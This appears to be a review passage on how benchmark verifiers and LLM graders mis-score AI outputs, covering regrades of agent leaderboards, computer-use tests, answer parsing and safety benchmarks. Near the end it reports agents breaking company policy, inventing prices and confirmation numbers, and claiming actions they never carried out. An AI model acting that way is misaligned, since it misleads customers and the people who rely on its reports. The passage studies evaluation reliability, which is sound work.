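Some newer protocol tests have experts check the rubric but not the grades. *BenchBench-Protocol*, by Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), asks models to adapt published protocols to new experiments. The LLM grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, scores one criterion at a time, awarding 0, 1 or 2 points, which the software weights by importance. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each of the 149 tasks and its rubric. To check the grading, Sivakumar and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5, regrade 20 tasks.

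The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time, and their marks were almost never more than one point apart. However, Claude Opus 5 gave all nine tested models higher scores than GPT-5.6 Terra did, by 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points, with an average difference of 5.7. Ignoring the weights, this average implies that Claude Opus 5 gave the higher mark in roughly four in five disagreements. Sivakumar and colleagues write that they saw no significant scoring differences between the graders, but the confidence intervals in their table exclude zero for every model.

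The largest increase was for Claude Opus 5's own answers. Claude Opus 5 may mark its own writing too generously, or GPT-5.6 Terra may miss content that Claude Opus 5 detects. Comparing the two models' marks can't show which explanation is right, because neither set of marks is known to be correct.

Expert checks of grades are not always independent. In *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which scored 376 generated protocols, experts reviewed software-assisted assessments and then confirmed the final scores. An expert who starts from a proposed score may accept its omissions, so this review is weaker evidence than a separate reading.

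The choice of outputs also limits which grader errors a study can find. In the petunia study, Pencharz and colleagues had two experts grade five solutions per task, picked at random from those the LLM grader had already rated feasible. This was a sensible way to find dangerous outputs, and it showed that the grader was too generous. But the experts never saw the solutions the grader had failed, so the study could not have shown whether it also failed good ones.

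### Finding an item and locating it

A grader can be right that an output contains an item but wrong about where the item is. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM grader to train models on maths problems. For each rubric item, the grader decides whether the solution satisfies it and which step it belongs to. Two team members annotated 664 items from 100 solutions independently of the grader. They agreed with the grader about whether the solution satisfied the item in 89.3% of cases. When both the grader and the humans named a specific step, they named the same one only 80.7% of the time.

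The lower figure is not surprising, since the grader has to choose the step "most closely associated" with an item, and the relevant work can extend over several steps. The lower accuracy would matter more in a protocol test that checks the order of steps, because the test has to locate both steps of a pair. If it located each step correctly 80.7% of the time and the errors were independent, it would locate both correctly about 65% of the time, although some wrong locations would not change the order.

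Xie and colleagues also had the grader repeat its grading of ten solutions ten times. Its verdicts on whether an item was satisfied agreed with each other 98.3% of the time. It therefore disagreed with the human readers much more often than with itself, which suggests that most of those disagreements would recur if it graded the solutions again, so a consistency test would not detect them.

Agreement can also depend on the kind of item. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on analyzing microscope images. Claude Sonnet 5, which can read both text and images, checks the code, logs and figures an agent produces against a rubric. A cell biologist reviewed 20 runs item by item without seeing the grader's decisions. The two agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both decided.

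Pan and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement relative to chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.67 overall, 0.87 for items about whether the agent had understood its input, and 0.47 for items about the choice of tools. The overall figure would overstate the reliability of an evaluation that consisted mainly of judgements about tools.

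The 87% leaves out items that the grader could not decide. The biologist reached a decision on 1,085 items, and the grader gave no verdict on 163 of them, or 15%. *BIABench* excludes undecided items from an agent's score and reports their share separately. A benchmark that counted undecided items as failures would mark every satisfied item among them as missed.

### Why high agreement can hide an under-count

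Panda, Pan, Xie and their colleagues all report agreement of between 87% and 90%, but this doesn't show which way the errors go. Panda and colleagues found 14 over-counts and four under-counts. In the image study, the grader failed 7% of the items that the biologist had passed and passed 27% of those the biologist had failed. These errors nearly cancelled, so the grader's pass rate was only two percentage points higher than the biologist's. The published agreement figures for the maths grader don't show the direction of its errors.

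An invented example shows how much difference the direction makes. Suppose a set of outputs should contain 1,000 steps in total, of which 900 are present and 100 are absent. Two verifiers each make 90 errors:

| | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Present steps missed | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Absent steps credited | 0 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Agreement with human reading | 91% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.50 |
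| Reported share of steps present | 81% | 90% |

Verifier X reports a score nine points too low, while Verifier Y reports the right score because its misses and false credits cancel. Agreement is the same for both, but kappa is higher for X, so choosing a verifier for this test by kappa would select the one with the wrong score. Y is still a poor choice for judging individual outputs, since it credits nearly half of the absent steps. The correction formula needs sensitivity and specificity separately, and neither agreement nor kappa provides them.

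Agreement also looks better when most steps are present. In this example, a verifier that reported every step as present would agree with the human reader on 90% of the steps without reading anything. In a test where most steps are absent, a verifier that found nothing would have similarly high agreement. This is a particular problem for dangerous-capability tests with weak models, where people expect low scores.

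Correlation can hide a one-sided error. If a grader scores every output two points lower than experts do, its scores still correlate perfectly with theirs. Pencharz and colleagues report that their results correlated strongly with expert grades after several rounds of changes to the rubric and prompt, but the experts downgraded most of the solutions they checked.

A correlation calculated from averages can also be much higher than one calculated from single outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how agents plan experiments, compares LLM grades with those of two independent experts. For one of the skills it tests, predicting results, the correlations were 0.862 and 0.920 when each data point was a model's average score, but 0.590 and 0.723 when each point was a single record of an agent's work. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the grader may rank models well and still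 be unreliable on individual outputs. Systematic errors don't cancel, and *Beyond Accuracy* reports this bias separately for part of its human check.

The experts did not agree closely with each other on single records either. The correlation between experts was 0.651, about the same as between the experts and the LLM grades, so a verifier that differs from one expert's reading has not necessarily made an error.

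### Errors that the sample doesn't contain

A hand-read sample can be used to estimate sensitivity and specificity for similar outputs, but it can easily miss a rare bug. If a bug affects 1% of outputs, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of containing no affected output, and a sample of 20 has an 82% chance. If it affects 0.1% of outputs, the chance is 86% even with a sample of 150. Rare bugs barely change the overall score, but they can still matter because the affected outputs may all come from one model or one type of task.

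New output formats cause a similar problem. The maths grader relies on "### Step N" headings, which the prompt tells the model to write, and Xie and colleagues warn that their method may not work on reasoning without them. The human readers for *Beyond Accuracy* saw only outputs from its standard prompt. *Beyond Accuracy* states that this check does not directly validate the grades for its prompt that divides the work into four steps. An agreement figure can also become outdated when a new model arrives, even if nobody has changed the verifier. If evaluators had checked the "Step k" counter only on models that reliably write markers, they would have had no warning about Nemotron.

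Human readers can also share the verifier's errors. The experts in the petunia study applied the rubric strictly, which makes their grades easier to compare with the LLM's. But if a solution uses a valid method that the rubric omits, both will wrongly mark it down, and the study will count the verdict as correct because they agree. Dev and colleagues also warn that human graders make mistakes, and that wrong reference scores may limit how much further the measured error can fall. Adding more readers with the same rubric would make the agreement figure more precise but would not reveal the missing method. An expert who first judged the solution without the rubric would have a better chance of noticing it.

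## Audits that regraded stored outputs of agents and chatbots

An agreement study estimates how often a verifier is wrong, while a regrade measures how much those errors change a score. Because the old and new verifiers grade the same stored outputs, the whole change comes from the grading.

Changing the agent at the same time removes this advantage. Princeton University's *HAL*, the home page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench test after the team moved it to a new *scaffold* (the software that turns a model into an agent) and corrected a few grading errors by hand. This combined result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

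### An airline agent graded half the time

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares agents on several public benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced it, describes 21,730 runs on shared software meant to eliminate common implementation bugs. The team published its logs, so Liu could check the grading independently.

One of the benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has 50 tasks in which an agent handles flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran the same models in two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the Generalist, which HAL uses across benchmarks. On the leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting ranked first with 56% under Tool-Calling but 24th out of 26 with 18% under the Generalist. Using a general-purpose agent seemed to greatly reduce accuracy on a specialised test.

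TAU-bench grades an episode (one attempt at a task) only after it has formally ended. An episode ends when the agent calls certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist agent works through the task in its own loop, sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the verifier never compares the database with the expected result, and the software stores a zero. The verifier ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes and 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent had not run out of steps.

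Liu replayed the agent's own actions in the benchmark's environment and applied the original scoring rule, without calling any model. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed. Across the nine models that HAL had run in both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

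| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, published | Generalist, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

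The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, though by three points or less with five of them. Its leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset these deficits. Each row is based on 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, too few to tell whether a gap of a few points is real.

By the benchmark's own rule, the verifier had a sensitivity of about 70% for the Generalist (0.30 divided by 0.43) and nearly 100% for Tool-Calling. The fraction of episodes graded would not have been enough to work this out. Dividing the Generalist's 0.30 by its graded fraction, 0.51, gives a pass rate of 0.59, which is much too high because the ungraded episodes passed less often than the graded ones.

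One objection to the corrected score is that most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would pass them too. Liu replies that Tool-Calling had always been graded with the same leniency, and that the Generalist's accuracy also rose, from 0.28 to 0.33, on tasks that require a change to the database. In all 23 of the ungraded episodes that passed, the agent's own actions included the required change.

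The reply shows that the leaderboard recorded solved tasks as failures. It also means the correction is only five points on the most demanding tasks. The tie therefore depends heavily on a lenient rule and is weak evidence that the two scaffolds are equally good at changing bookings.

Liu also tested the replay on episodes that the verifier had already graded. It reproduced the stored result for 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. In nearly all the Generalist mismatches, the replay failed an episode that the original verifier had passed, so 0.43 is probably slightly too low.

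### Steps that the agent never took

The airline records had another fault. They mixed the reference solution's actions with the agent's, which would make any verifier that looks for steps in them unreliable. TAU-bench's verifier determines what the database should contain by resetting it and carrying out the reference solution. The verifier and the agent use the same function to carry out actions, and that function adds every action to a single list, which HAL saved as the agent's actions.

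Liu compared the lists with the tool calls in the models' raw outputs and found the verifier's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution, so a step-checking verifier would give those episodes full marks. The extra actions also explain why many records did not match their scores. Replaying the stored list reproduced the score for 70% of records whose reference solution had at least two actions besides those that end the episode. Removing the verifier's actions first raised this to 92%.

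The first version of Liu's audit missed some of the verifier's extra actions because it looked only at the end of each record, where they usually appear. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, HAL's software added the closing message after the verifier had run, which left the verifier's actions in the middle. The audit therefore classed 73 graded episodes as ungraded, and Liu published a correction in November 2026.

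Liu had reported both errors to HAL's maintainers on 3 September, along with a third that counted some costs twice. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. The leaderboard now has a notice that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and that users should strip the reference actions from the records. The scores and records are unchanged, and the notice doesn't reach people who had already downloaded the data or copied a score into a paper.

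### Failed runs on computer-use benchmarks

HAL's main grading error came from a verifier that did not run, but in other benchmarks the verifier runs and rejects good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among agents that operate websites and desktop software. They took 150 public *trajectories* (step-by-step records of agents' runs) that a benchmark had scored as failures.

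GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently read every trajectory, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then read 104 of them without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or why the agent failed. The human readers decided those cases, by majority vote where they differed, and the models' shared verdict was used for the other 46.

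| Benchmark | Failures read | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14%) | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (22%) | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13%) | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **All** | **150** | **16 (10.7%)** | **7 (4.7%)** | **5 (3.3%)** |

The causes differ between benchmarks. WebArena's verifier compares text, and it rejected a correct list of the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. OSWorld's verifiers inspect the final state of the computer and missed valid solutions that the benchmark's developers had not anticipated. The broken tasks were mostly web searches in AssistantBench, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs or search engines that did not work. One OSWorld task was also broken because it asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery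 data.

Dong and colleagues found no errors by WorkArena's verifier, which checks records in a business database. But they had only 24 trajectories, so its share of wrongly failed runs could still be as high as about 14%. The overall figure of 10.7% has a 95% interval of 6.7% to 16.6% and depends on how many trajectories they took from each benchmark.

The results also depended on who read the trajectories. On the 104 trajectories that all four readers read, the share of failures they attributed to the benchmark ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. That set contains the hardest cases, so the readers would probably agree more closely on a random sample. An audit based on text logs alone would have missed many of the verifiers' errors, since without screenshots GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

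Dong and colleagues sampled only failed runs, so their figures do not cover bad runs that passed. The 10.7% is a share of those failed runs, so it does not measure sensitivity, which is calculated over the good runs.

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 web-agent trajectories, including those the verifier had passed. Dong and colleagues drew 93 of their failures from this collection. On WebArena, the published averages imply that about 24% of the runs the verifier failed were actually successful, close to the 22% that Dong and colleagues found. The averages also imply a sensitivity of only about 54%, meaning the verifier passed just over half of the successful runs. Because it failed most runs, the ones it failed wrongly made up nearly half of all successes.

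Lù and colleagues report that, across five benchmarks, the official verifiers passed 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One verifier rejected a full-sentence answer naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name itself. The experts also rejected 16% of the runs that the verifiers had passed. These errors affected models unequally, which reversed a ranking on WebArena. Its verifier gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6%, while the experts gave them 33.3% and 42.3%.

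Some of the experts' labels are disputed. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert reviewed 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had marked as successful and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the agent was asked to open an item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. If the original labels are often too generous, the official verifiers missed fewer real successes than the 55.9% suggests.

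OSWorld's scoring scripts appear to err almost entirely by failing runs that succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a check of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, to which the scripts had given a success rate of 55.9%. The researchers read every run that had passed and found no false positives. Two of them then read the failures and agreed on 34 false negatives. If the agent attempted all 369 OSWorld tasks, its true success rate was about 65%, and the scripts passed about 86% of its successful runs.

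These false negatives again involved solutions that the scripts did not cover. One task was to change a browser's language to Korean, and the agent did it with a typed command instead of the menus. Another was to rename a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg", but the agent named the file "Mount Huashan.jpg".

### Unreadable answers in multiple-choice tests

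A multiple-choice verifier needs a rule for replies in which it finds no answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) tested how much that rule matters. The study collected answers from five small open models that read both images and text, and scored them with the official code of eight benchmarks. When they find no option letter, some verifiers guess at random, and others choose the option whose wording most resembles the reply. A verifier can also *abstain* by marking the reply wrong.

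MMAD, a test of industrial inspection, uses the resemblance rule. One question was whether a part was defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and one model replied, "The object is a nail." The verifier matched this reply to "Yes", the correct answer, and gave the model credit.

The table compares the official score with the score under abstention on the same stored replies, for the two models whose scores changed most on MMAD.

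| Benchmark and official rule | Pixtral 12B: no letter found | Pixtral 12B: change in score | Llama 3.2 11B: no letter found | Llama 3.2 11B: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD: most similar option | 29% | +21.2 points | 37% | +22.0 points |
| PMC-VQA: most similar option, for every reply | 61% | +7.5 points | 12% | −19.0 points |
| MathVision: abstain | 69% | 0 | 54% | 0 |

On MMAD, the other three models always gave a readable letter, so their scores did not change at all.

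On PMC-VQA, a medical test, the same kind of matching lowered Llama's score because the verifier applies it to every reply, even one with a clear letter. On 153 of 600 questions, the verifier's own parser read Llama's letter as correct, but the matching step replaced it with a wrong option. These replacements lowered the score by 25.5 points. The matching step also changed some wrong letters to correct ones, so the net loss on readable replies was 21 points. Lucky matches on unreadable replies added only two points.

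MathVision's score does not change because its official rule is already abstention. Unreadable replies therefore earned no undeserved credit, but the verifier may still have missed correct answers. Human readers found both kinds of error in 110 unreadable MMAD replies. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of the replies, but the resemblance rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. In 17%, the model had given the correct answer in words, such as "No.", which abstention would have marked wrong.

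The clearest case of missed answers was ScienceQA. Its verifier accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", and Llama usually added the brackets. The verifier found no answer in 84% of Llama's replies and picked an option at random for each of them. Accepting both formats, and abstaining on replies that were still unreadable, raised the score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved Llama from last place to fourth. The random guesses had added about 30 points to the original score, which partly hid the fault. Without them, Llama would have scored about 15%, which might have prompted someone to investigate.

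A grading program can also find a letter in every reply and still give the wrong score. The MMAD developers released 13 versions of their evaluation program. Eleven take the last option letter in a reply, and two take the first. The choice makes no difference for a one-letter answer, but a reasoning model tends to repeat the options before it chooses. On the same replies, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78.4% with the last letter and 68.9% with the first. The last letter always matched the answer the model settled on.

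Hasan and Lwowski avoided parsing by choosing the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. This method had its own bias towards "A", which it chose for 459 of 600 questions put to Llama on another medical test, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time. A better parser worked well on MathVista, a maths test whose official code asks a language model to extract the answer before matching it. Matching the raw replies inflated scores by about ten points, and the extraction step reduced this to 0.9.

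Most changes outside MMAD, PMC-VQA and ScienceQA were below five points, and changing only the rule for unreadable replies did not reliably alter any ranking. All five models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Larger models usually follow format instructions better, so unreadable replies should affect them less, but the first-or-last-letter problem could affect any model that reasons before it answers.

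### What stored outputs can't show

A regrade can only correct the score for what the model did. Liu could determine whether the database was right when the Generalist stopped, but not what would have happened if the simulated customer had replied. The agent might have fixed a mistake or made a new one. The regrade also doesn't remove differences between the scaffolds. Tool-Calling gives the model the airline's policy at the start, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it, and the two have different step limits. The tie therefore applies to the scaffolds as HAL built them and doesn't show whether general or specialised design is better.

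Applying the original scoring rule preserves any mistakes in the answer key. Another HAL page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. *SABER* (2025) likewise found that annotation errors and underspecified tasks artificially limit scores in this family of tests. An evaluator with a corrected key could regrade the stored episodes again, but episodes with a misleading task description would need a rerun, as would the AssistantBench runs that ended at a search engine that no longer worked.

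A regrade can also introduce errors. Liu found that the regrading command for τ²-bench, a related benchmark, rebuilt some environments without tools that the original runs had used.

Hasan and Lwowski had limited chatbot replies on MMAD to 16 tokens, which may have cut some replies off before the model gave an answer letter. When they reran both models with a limit of 64 tokens, the share of unreadable replies fell only from 29% to 27% for Pixtral and from 37% to 33% for Llama.

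## Verifier errors found in safety tests

No published safety evaluation seems to report both a verifier that under-counted a protocol's steps and the scores before and after the fix. The nearest cases are a medical test that went through six bug fixes and a robot benchmark whose verifier missed collisions. The lack of a direct case is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the documents most likely to mention one contain little about changes to grading.

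AI companies publish many of their safety results in *system cards*, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 opens with a list of corrections, none of which involves a verifier. One replaces a chart that showed scores from the wrong set of test questions, and most of the others fix typos or move text.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that graders and other details of measurement change over time, so its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards. Readers can compare the new models with some older ones whose results are also in the card, but if a score differs from an earlier card, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the grader. This matters because the card also compares scores with thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded them in three of the four tests of whether a model can help a novice create a known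 biological or chemical threat. One of the four tests gives credit only for responses that select every true statement and no false one.

Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 test tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, keeps more systematic records. Its *Task Versioning* document requires a new version number for any change that could make results incomparable. Each test also has a changelog with links to the code changes, according to the project's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*. These records would help someone find a verifier fix, but measuring how much the fix changed the scores would require a regrade.

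### Misread steps in two agent tests

The closest match to an under-counted step is in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents multi-stage statistical analyses and tests, among other things, whether they stop. The verifier identifies each step by its method name. In 18 of 1,261 trials, a method name repeated its first word, as in `capability_capability_normal`, and the verifier treated such names as a sign that the agent had abstained. In a test of restraint, this error makes an agent look more cautious than it was. It affected at most 1.4% of trials, and its effect on the scores is unknown because the paper reports only results from the corrected verifier.

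The developers list other defects they found before publication. One reduced the reference solution's score from 1 to 0.706. Another let an analysis from an early stage count as evidence that the agent had taken a wrong turn later. An expert found the second defect in a blind review, after two rounds of independent review.

HealthCraft, a test of agents in emergency medicine, has scores from before and after a set of fixes. The agent works in a simulated hospital record system, where it can look up patients, order treatments and arrange transfers. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes 195 tasks with 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of them safety-critical. Failing one safety-critical criterion reduces the reward for the whole run to zero, so if the verifier overlooks a single precaution the agent took, the agent can lose credit for everything else it did.

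Dent fixed six bugs during the test's development. Four affected what the agent saw or could do. For example, some tools rejected valid requests, and some patient records lacked information that the criteria required. The fifth marked a patient transfer as complete before the log showed that the receiving hospital had agreed. The sixth was in the verifier, which ignored some qualifiers when reading the details of an agent's actions.

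The old verifier was mainly too generous, although Dent writes that the sixth bug made some safety-critical criteria impossible to satisfy, which would under-count satisfied criteria. When Dent scored the old runs with the new verifier, 611 verdicts changed, and 602 of them went from satisfied to unsatisfied. A verifier that ignores qualifiers would usually make this kind of error, because it accepts a drug at any dose when the criterion requires a certain dose. The other nine verdicts changed in the agent's favour, after a separate fix to how the verifier handled criteria with several clauses.

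| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed, before | 26.8% | 4.6% |
| Runs passed, after | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Average reward, before | 0.730 | 0.264 |
| Average reward, after | 0.634 | 0.546 |

These scores come from new runs as well as new grading, so they don't isolate the verifier's effect. Dent attributes much of GPT-5.4's improvement to the tool fixes, because GPT-5.4 follows the documented parameter names literally, while Claude adapts when it gets an error message. Claude led on both measures before and after, although Dent describes the result as a re-ordering of which model looks stronger. Claude's lead in average reward fell from 0.47 to 0.09.

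HealthCraft contains at least one clear case of a missed step. An LLM grader decides most of the criteria, and Dent rewrote 44 of these as checks on the agent's action log. The two methods disagreed on 63 of 264 verdicts. In one of these disagreements, the agent had placed a well-formed order that the simulator rejected because of its own bug. The LLM grader failed the agent, even though the criterion was whether it had attempted the order.

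Undeserved passes were far more common. In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the LLM grader passed the agent although the log contained no successful action of the required kind. Five of the six disagreements that reversed a safety-critical verdict were also undeserved passes.

At first, the log check accepted any failed order as an attempt so that agents would not be penalised for the simulator's bug. This wrongly credited an agent that had repeatedly left out a required field. Dent then limited the exception to errors on the simulator's side.

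### A robot benchmark that penalised success

VLA-Arena, the robot benchmark that Jiang tested with a motionless robot, ranks *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The verifier adds up a safety cost for each episode, and a model with a lower average cost counts as safer. Each violation adds 10 units. Some checks, such as whether the gripper is touching an obstacle, run at every moment, but the check for fallen objects runs once at the end.

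The developers replaced the verifier in July 2026 and labelled the change a non-breaking bug fix. The old version decided whether an object had fallen by comparing its final position and orientation with a stored starting pose, which was often wrong.

The 7 cm error in the tasks with static obstacles arose because the software calculated each object's starting height from a marker 6 cm below the object's actual base, then added 1 cm of clearance. The object dropped into place before the robot acted, and the verifier counted any drop of more than 5 cm as a fall.

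In the tasks with moving obstacles, the software stored a random orientation for each object and then turned the object to a different one. The verifier also mixed up the order of the four numbers that describe a rotation, which lowered the angle that counted as a fall from about 29 to 11 degrees. With the robot motionless, the verifier reported a fallen teapot in 1,352 of 1,560 trials. It never reported a fallen mug because the mugs' stored orientations happened to be right, so testing the check only on mugs would not have revealed the problem.

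These false falls counted only when the robot completed its task. They added 6.85 units to the average successful episode in the easiest tasks with moving obstacles, and 20 in the hardest static tasks.

Jiang measured the effect on two models, using 500 episodes from π₀ and 600 from SmolVLA. Both verifiers scored the same recorded movements.

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
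| **Old verifier:** average cost | 6.36 | 3.92 |
| Cost per success | 7.08 | 10.23 |
| Cost per failure | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| **New verifier:** average cost | 1.08 | 15.30 |
| Cost per success | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Cost per failure | 6.96 | 23.71 |

SmolVLA looked safer under the old verifier, but π₀ looks safer under the new one. Under the old verifier, SmolVLA had a higher cost per success, but it succeeded so much less often that its average cost was lower. Without the fall check, the old verifier would have shown a gap of only 0.15 units between the two models, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

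Removing the false falls alone would have produced a tie. Most of π₀'s lead under the new verifier comes from violations that the old one missed. In failed SmolVLA episodes, the old verifier recorded an average of 0.31 units for contact between the gripper and an obstacle, while the new one recorded 19.03. To check whether these contacts were real, Jiang examined SmolVLA episodes in which only the new verifier recorded this contact. In 79% of them, an obstacle had moved by more than 2 cm or tilted by at least 30 degrees, compared with 6% in a control check. The old verifier had missed many real collisions, which made the less capable model look safer.

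The size of the new gap depends partly on how the verifier adds up penalties. It penalizes every moment of contact, so a robot that leans against an obstacle accumulates a large total. π₀ still did better when Jiang counted only whether each episode contained a violation.

The reversal is well established for the five tasks in this part of the benchmark, and Jiang confirmed it with new random seeds under a plan fixed in advance. It may not hold for other tasks, since the gap varied widely among the five and would not be statistically significant if these tasks were treated as a random sample of possible tasks. Jiang also tested the explanation at the next difficulty level, using the motionless-robot trials and each model's number of successes to predict the loss from false falls. For the three models tested, the actual loss was 1.02 to 1.07 times the prediction. Forecasts of which model would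 lose more in total did less well. Two of the five confident ones came true, and the other three remained unresolved.

Another fault in the old verifier helped Jiang identify which published scores it had probably produced. In one group of tasks, a safety check tested for contact with an object that had no physical shape in the simulator, so it reported a violation every time the robot succeeded. The reported cost was therefore always exactly ten times the success rate and didn't measure safety. Of the 30 entries on the public leaderboard, 26 have exactly this ratio. This doesn't prove that the old verifier produced them, but so many exact matches would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

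From the published success rates, Jiang estimates that false falls make up about three quarters of the average cost of these entries in the easiest tasks with moving obstacles, and that at least six pairs of entries would change places without the false falls. The leaderboard doesn't include the recordings needed to check these estimates by regrading the entries. Anyone who installs the benchmark from the standard Python package index still gets the old verifier, as do users of 14 of the 18 public copies of the code. Jiang recommends publishing the verifier's version with every score.

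Jiang cautions that none of this validates the new verifier. It reported no falls in 5,720 trials with a motionless robot because it ignores the faulty stored poses, which are still in the code, and now checks only whether an object has tilted by more than 30 degrees. It would presumably miss an object that the robot pushed off a shelf and that landed upright, and trials in which nothing moves can't reveal this error.

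The new verifier also tends to penalize failed episodes more than successful ones. A failed episode lasts the full 300 steps, about three times as long as a typical success, which leaves more time for contacts to add up. Jiang tested whether the safety checks match a separate judgement of what is unsafe, using two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 instead of human annotators. The main test was inconclusive, and the two copies tended to make the same mistakes. Jiang therefore does not treat either verifier's order as a valid safety ranking.

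### Successful runs that broke the rules

Two studies of customer-service agents found rule violations in a large share of the runs scored as successful. The studies used τ-bench, whose airline tasks the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used, and its successor, τ²-bench. Both benchmarks give the agent a written company policy, but they mainly score whether the final database state and the agent's messages to the customer are correct.

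In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the correct result but breaks a rule on the way. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then graded every conversation on six further points: whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

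| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: original success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: success with no violation | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline: original success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: success with no violation | 44% | 30% | 9% |

On airline tasks, the share of successes that included at least one violation ranges from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. Counting only successes without violations also puts Kimi ahead of Mistral on retail tasks, where Mistral had the higher original score. Consistency across attempts drops even more. GPT-5 passed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts under the original rule, but only 24% without any violation.

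Some of these violations would matter to a real customer. Mistral often invented prices, confirmation numbers or flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's agreement and then never carried it out.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the grader had labelled corrupt and confirmed about 95% of them. Most of the wrong labels came from harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable", or from conversations that the simulator had cut short. This check supports the violations the grader reported but can't show how many it missed. That also makes the comparison between models less certain, because GPT-5 graded its own conversations. If it misses its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes, its 27% is too low.

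Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, reached a similar result with AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has an LLM check the conversation against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

Some of these violations are mild. In one example, a customer asked an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings, and the agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex flagged four of the agent's messages for containing both text for the customer and a tool call, which the airline's instructions forbid. It also flagged the remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense", because the agent is not supposed to give opinions. Finally, it flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. That step came from a plan AgentPex had generated itself,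 so the agent may not have disobeyed any instruction by skipping it.

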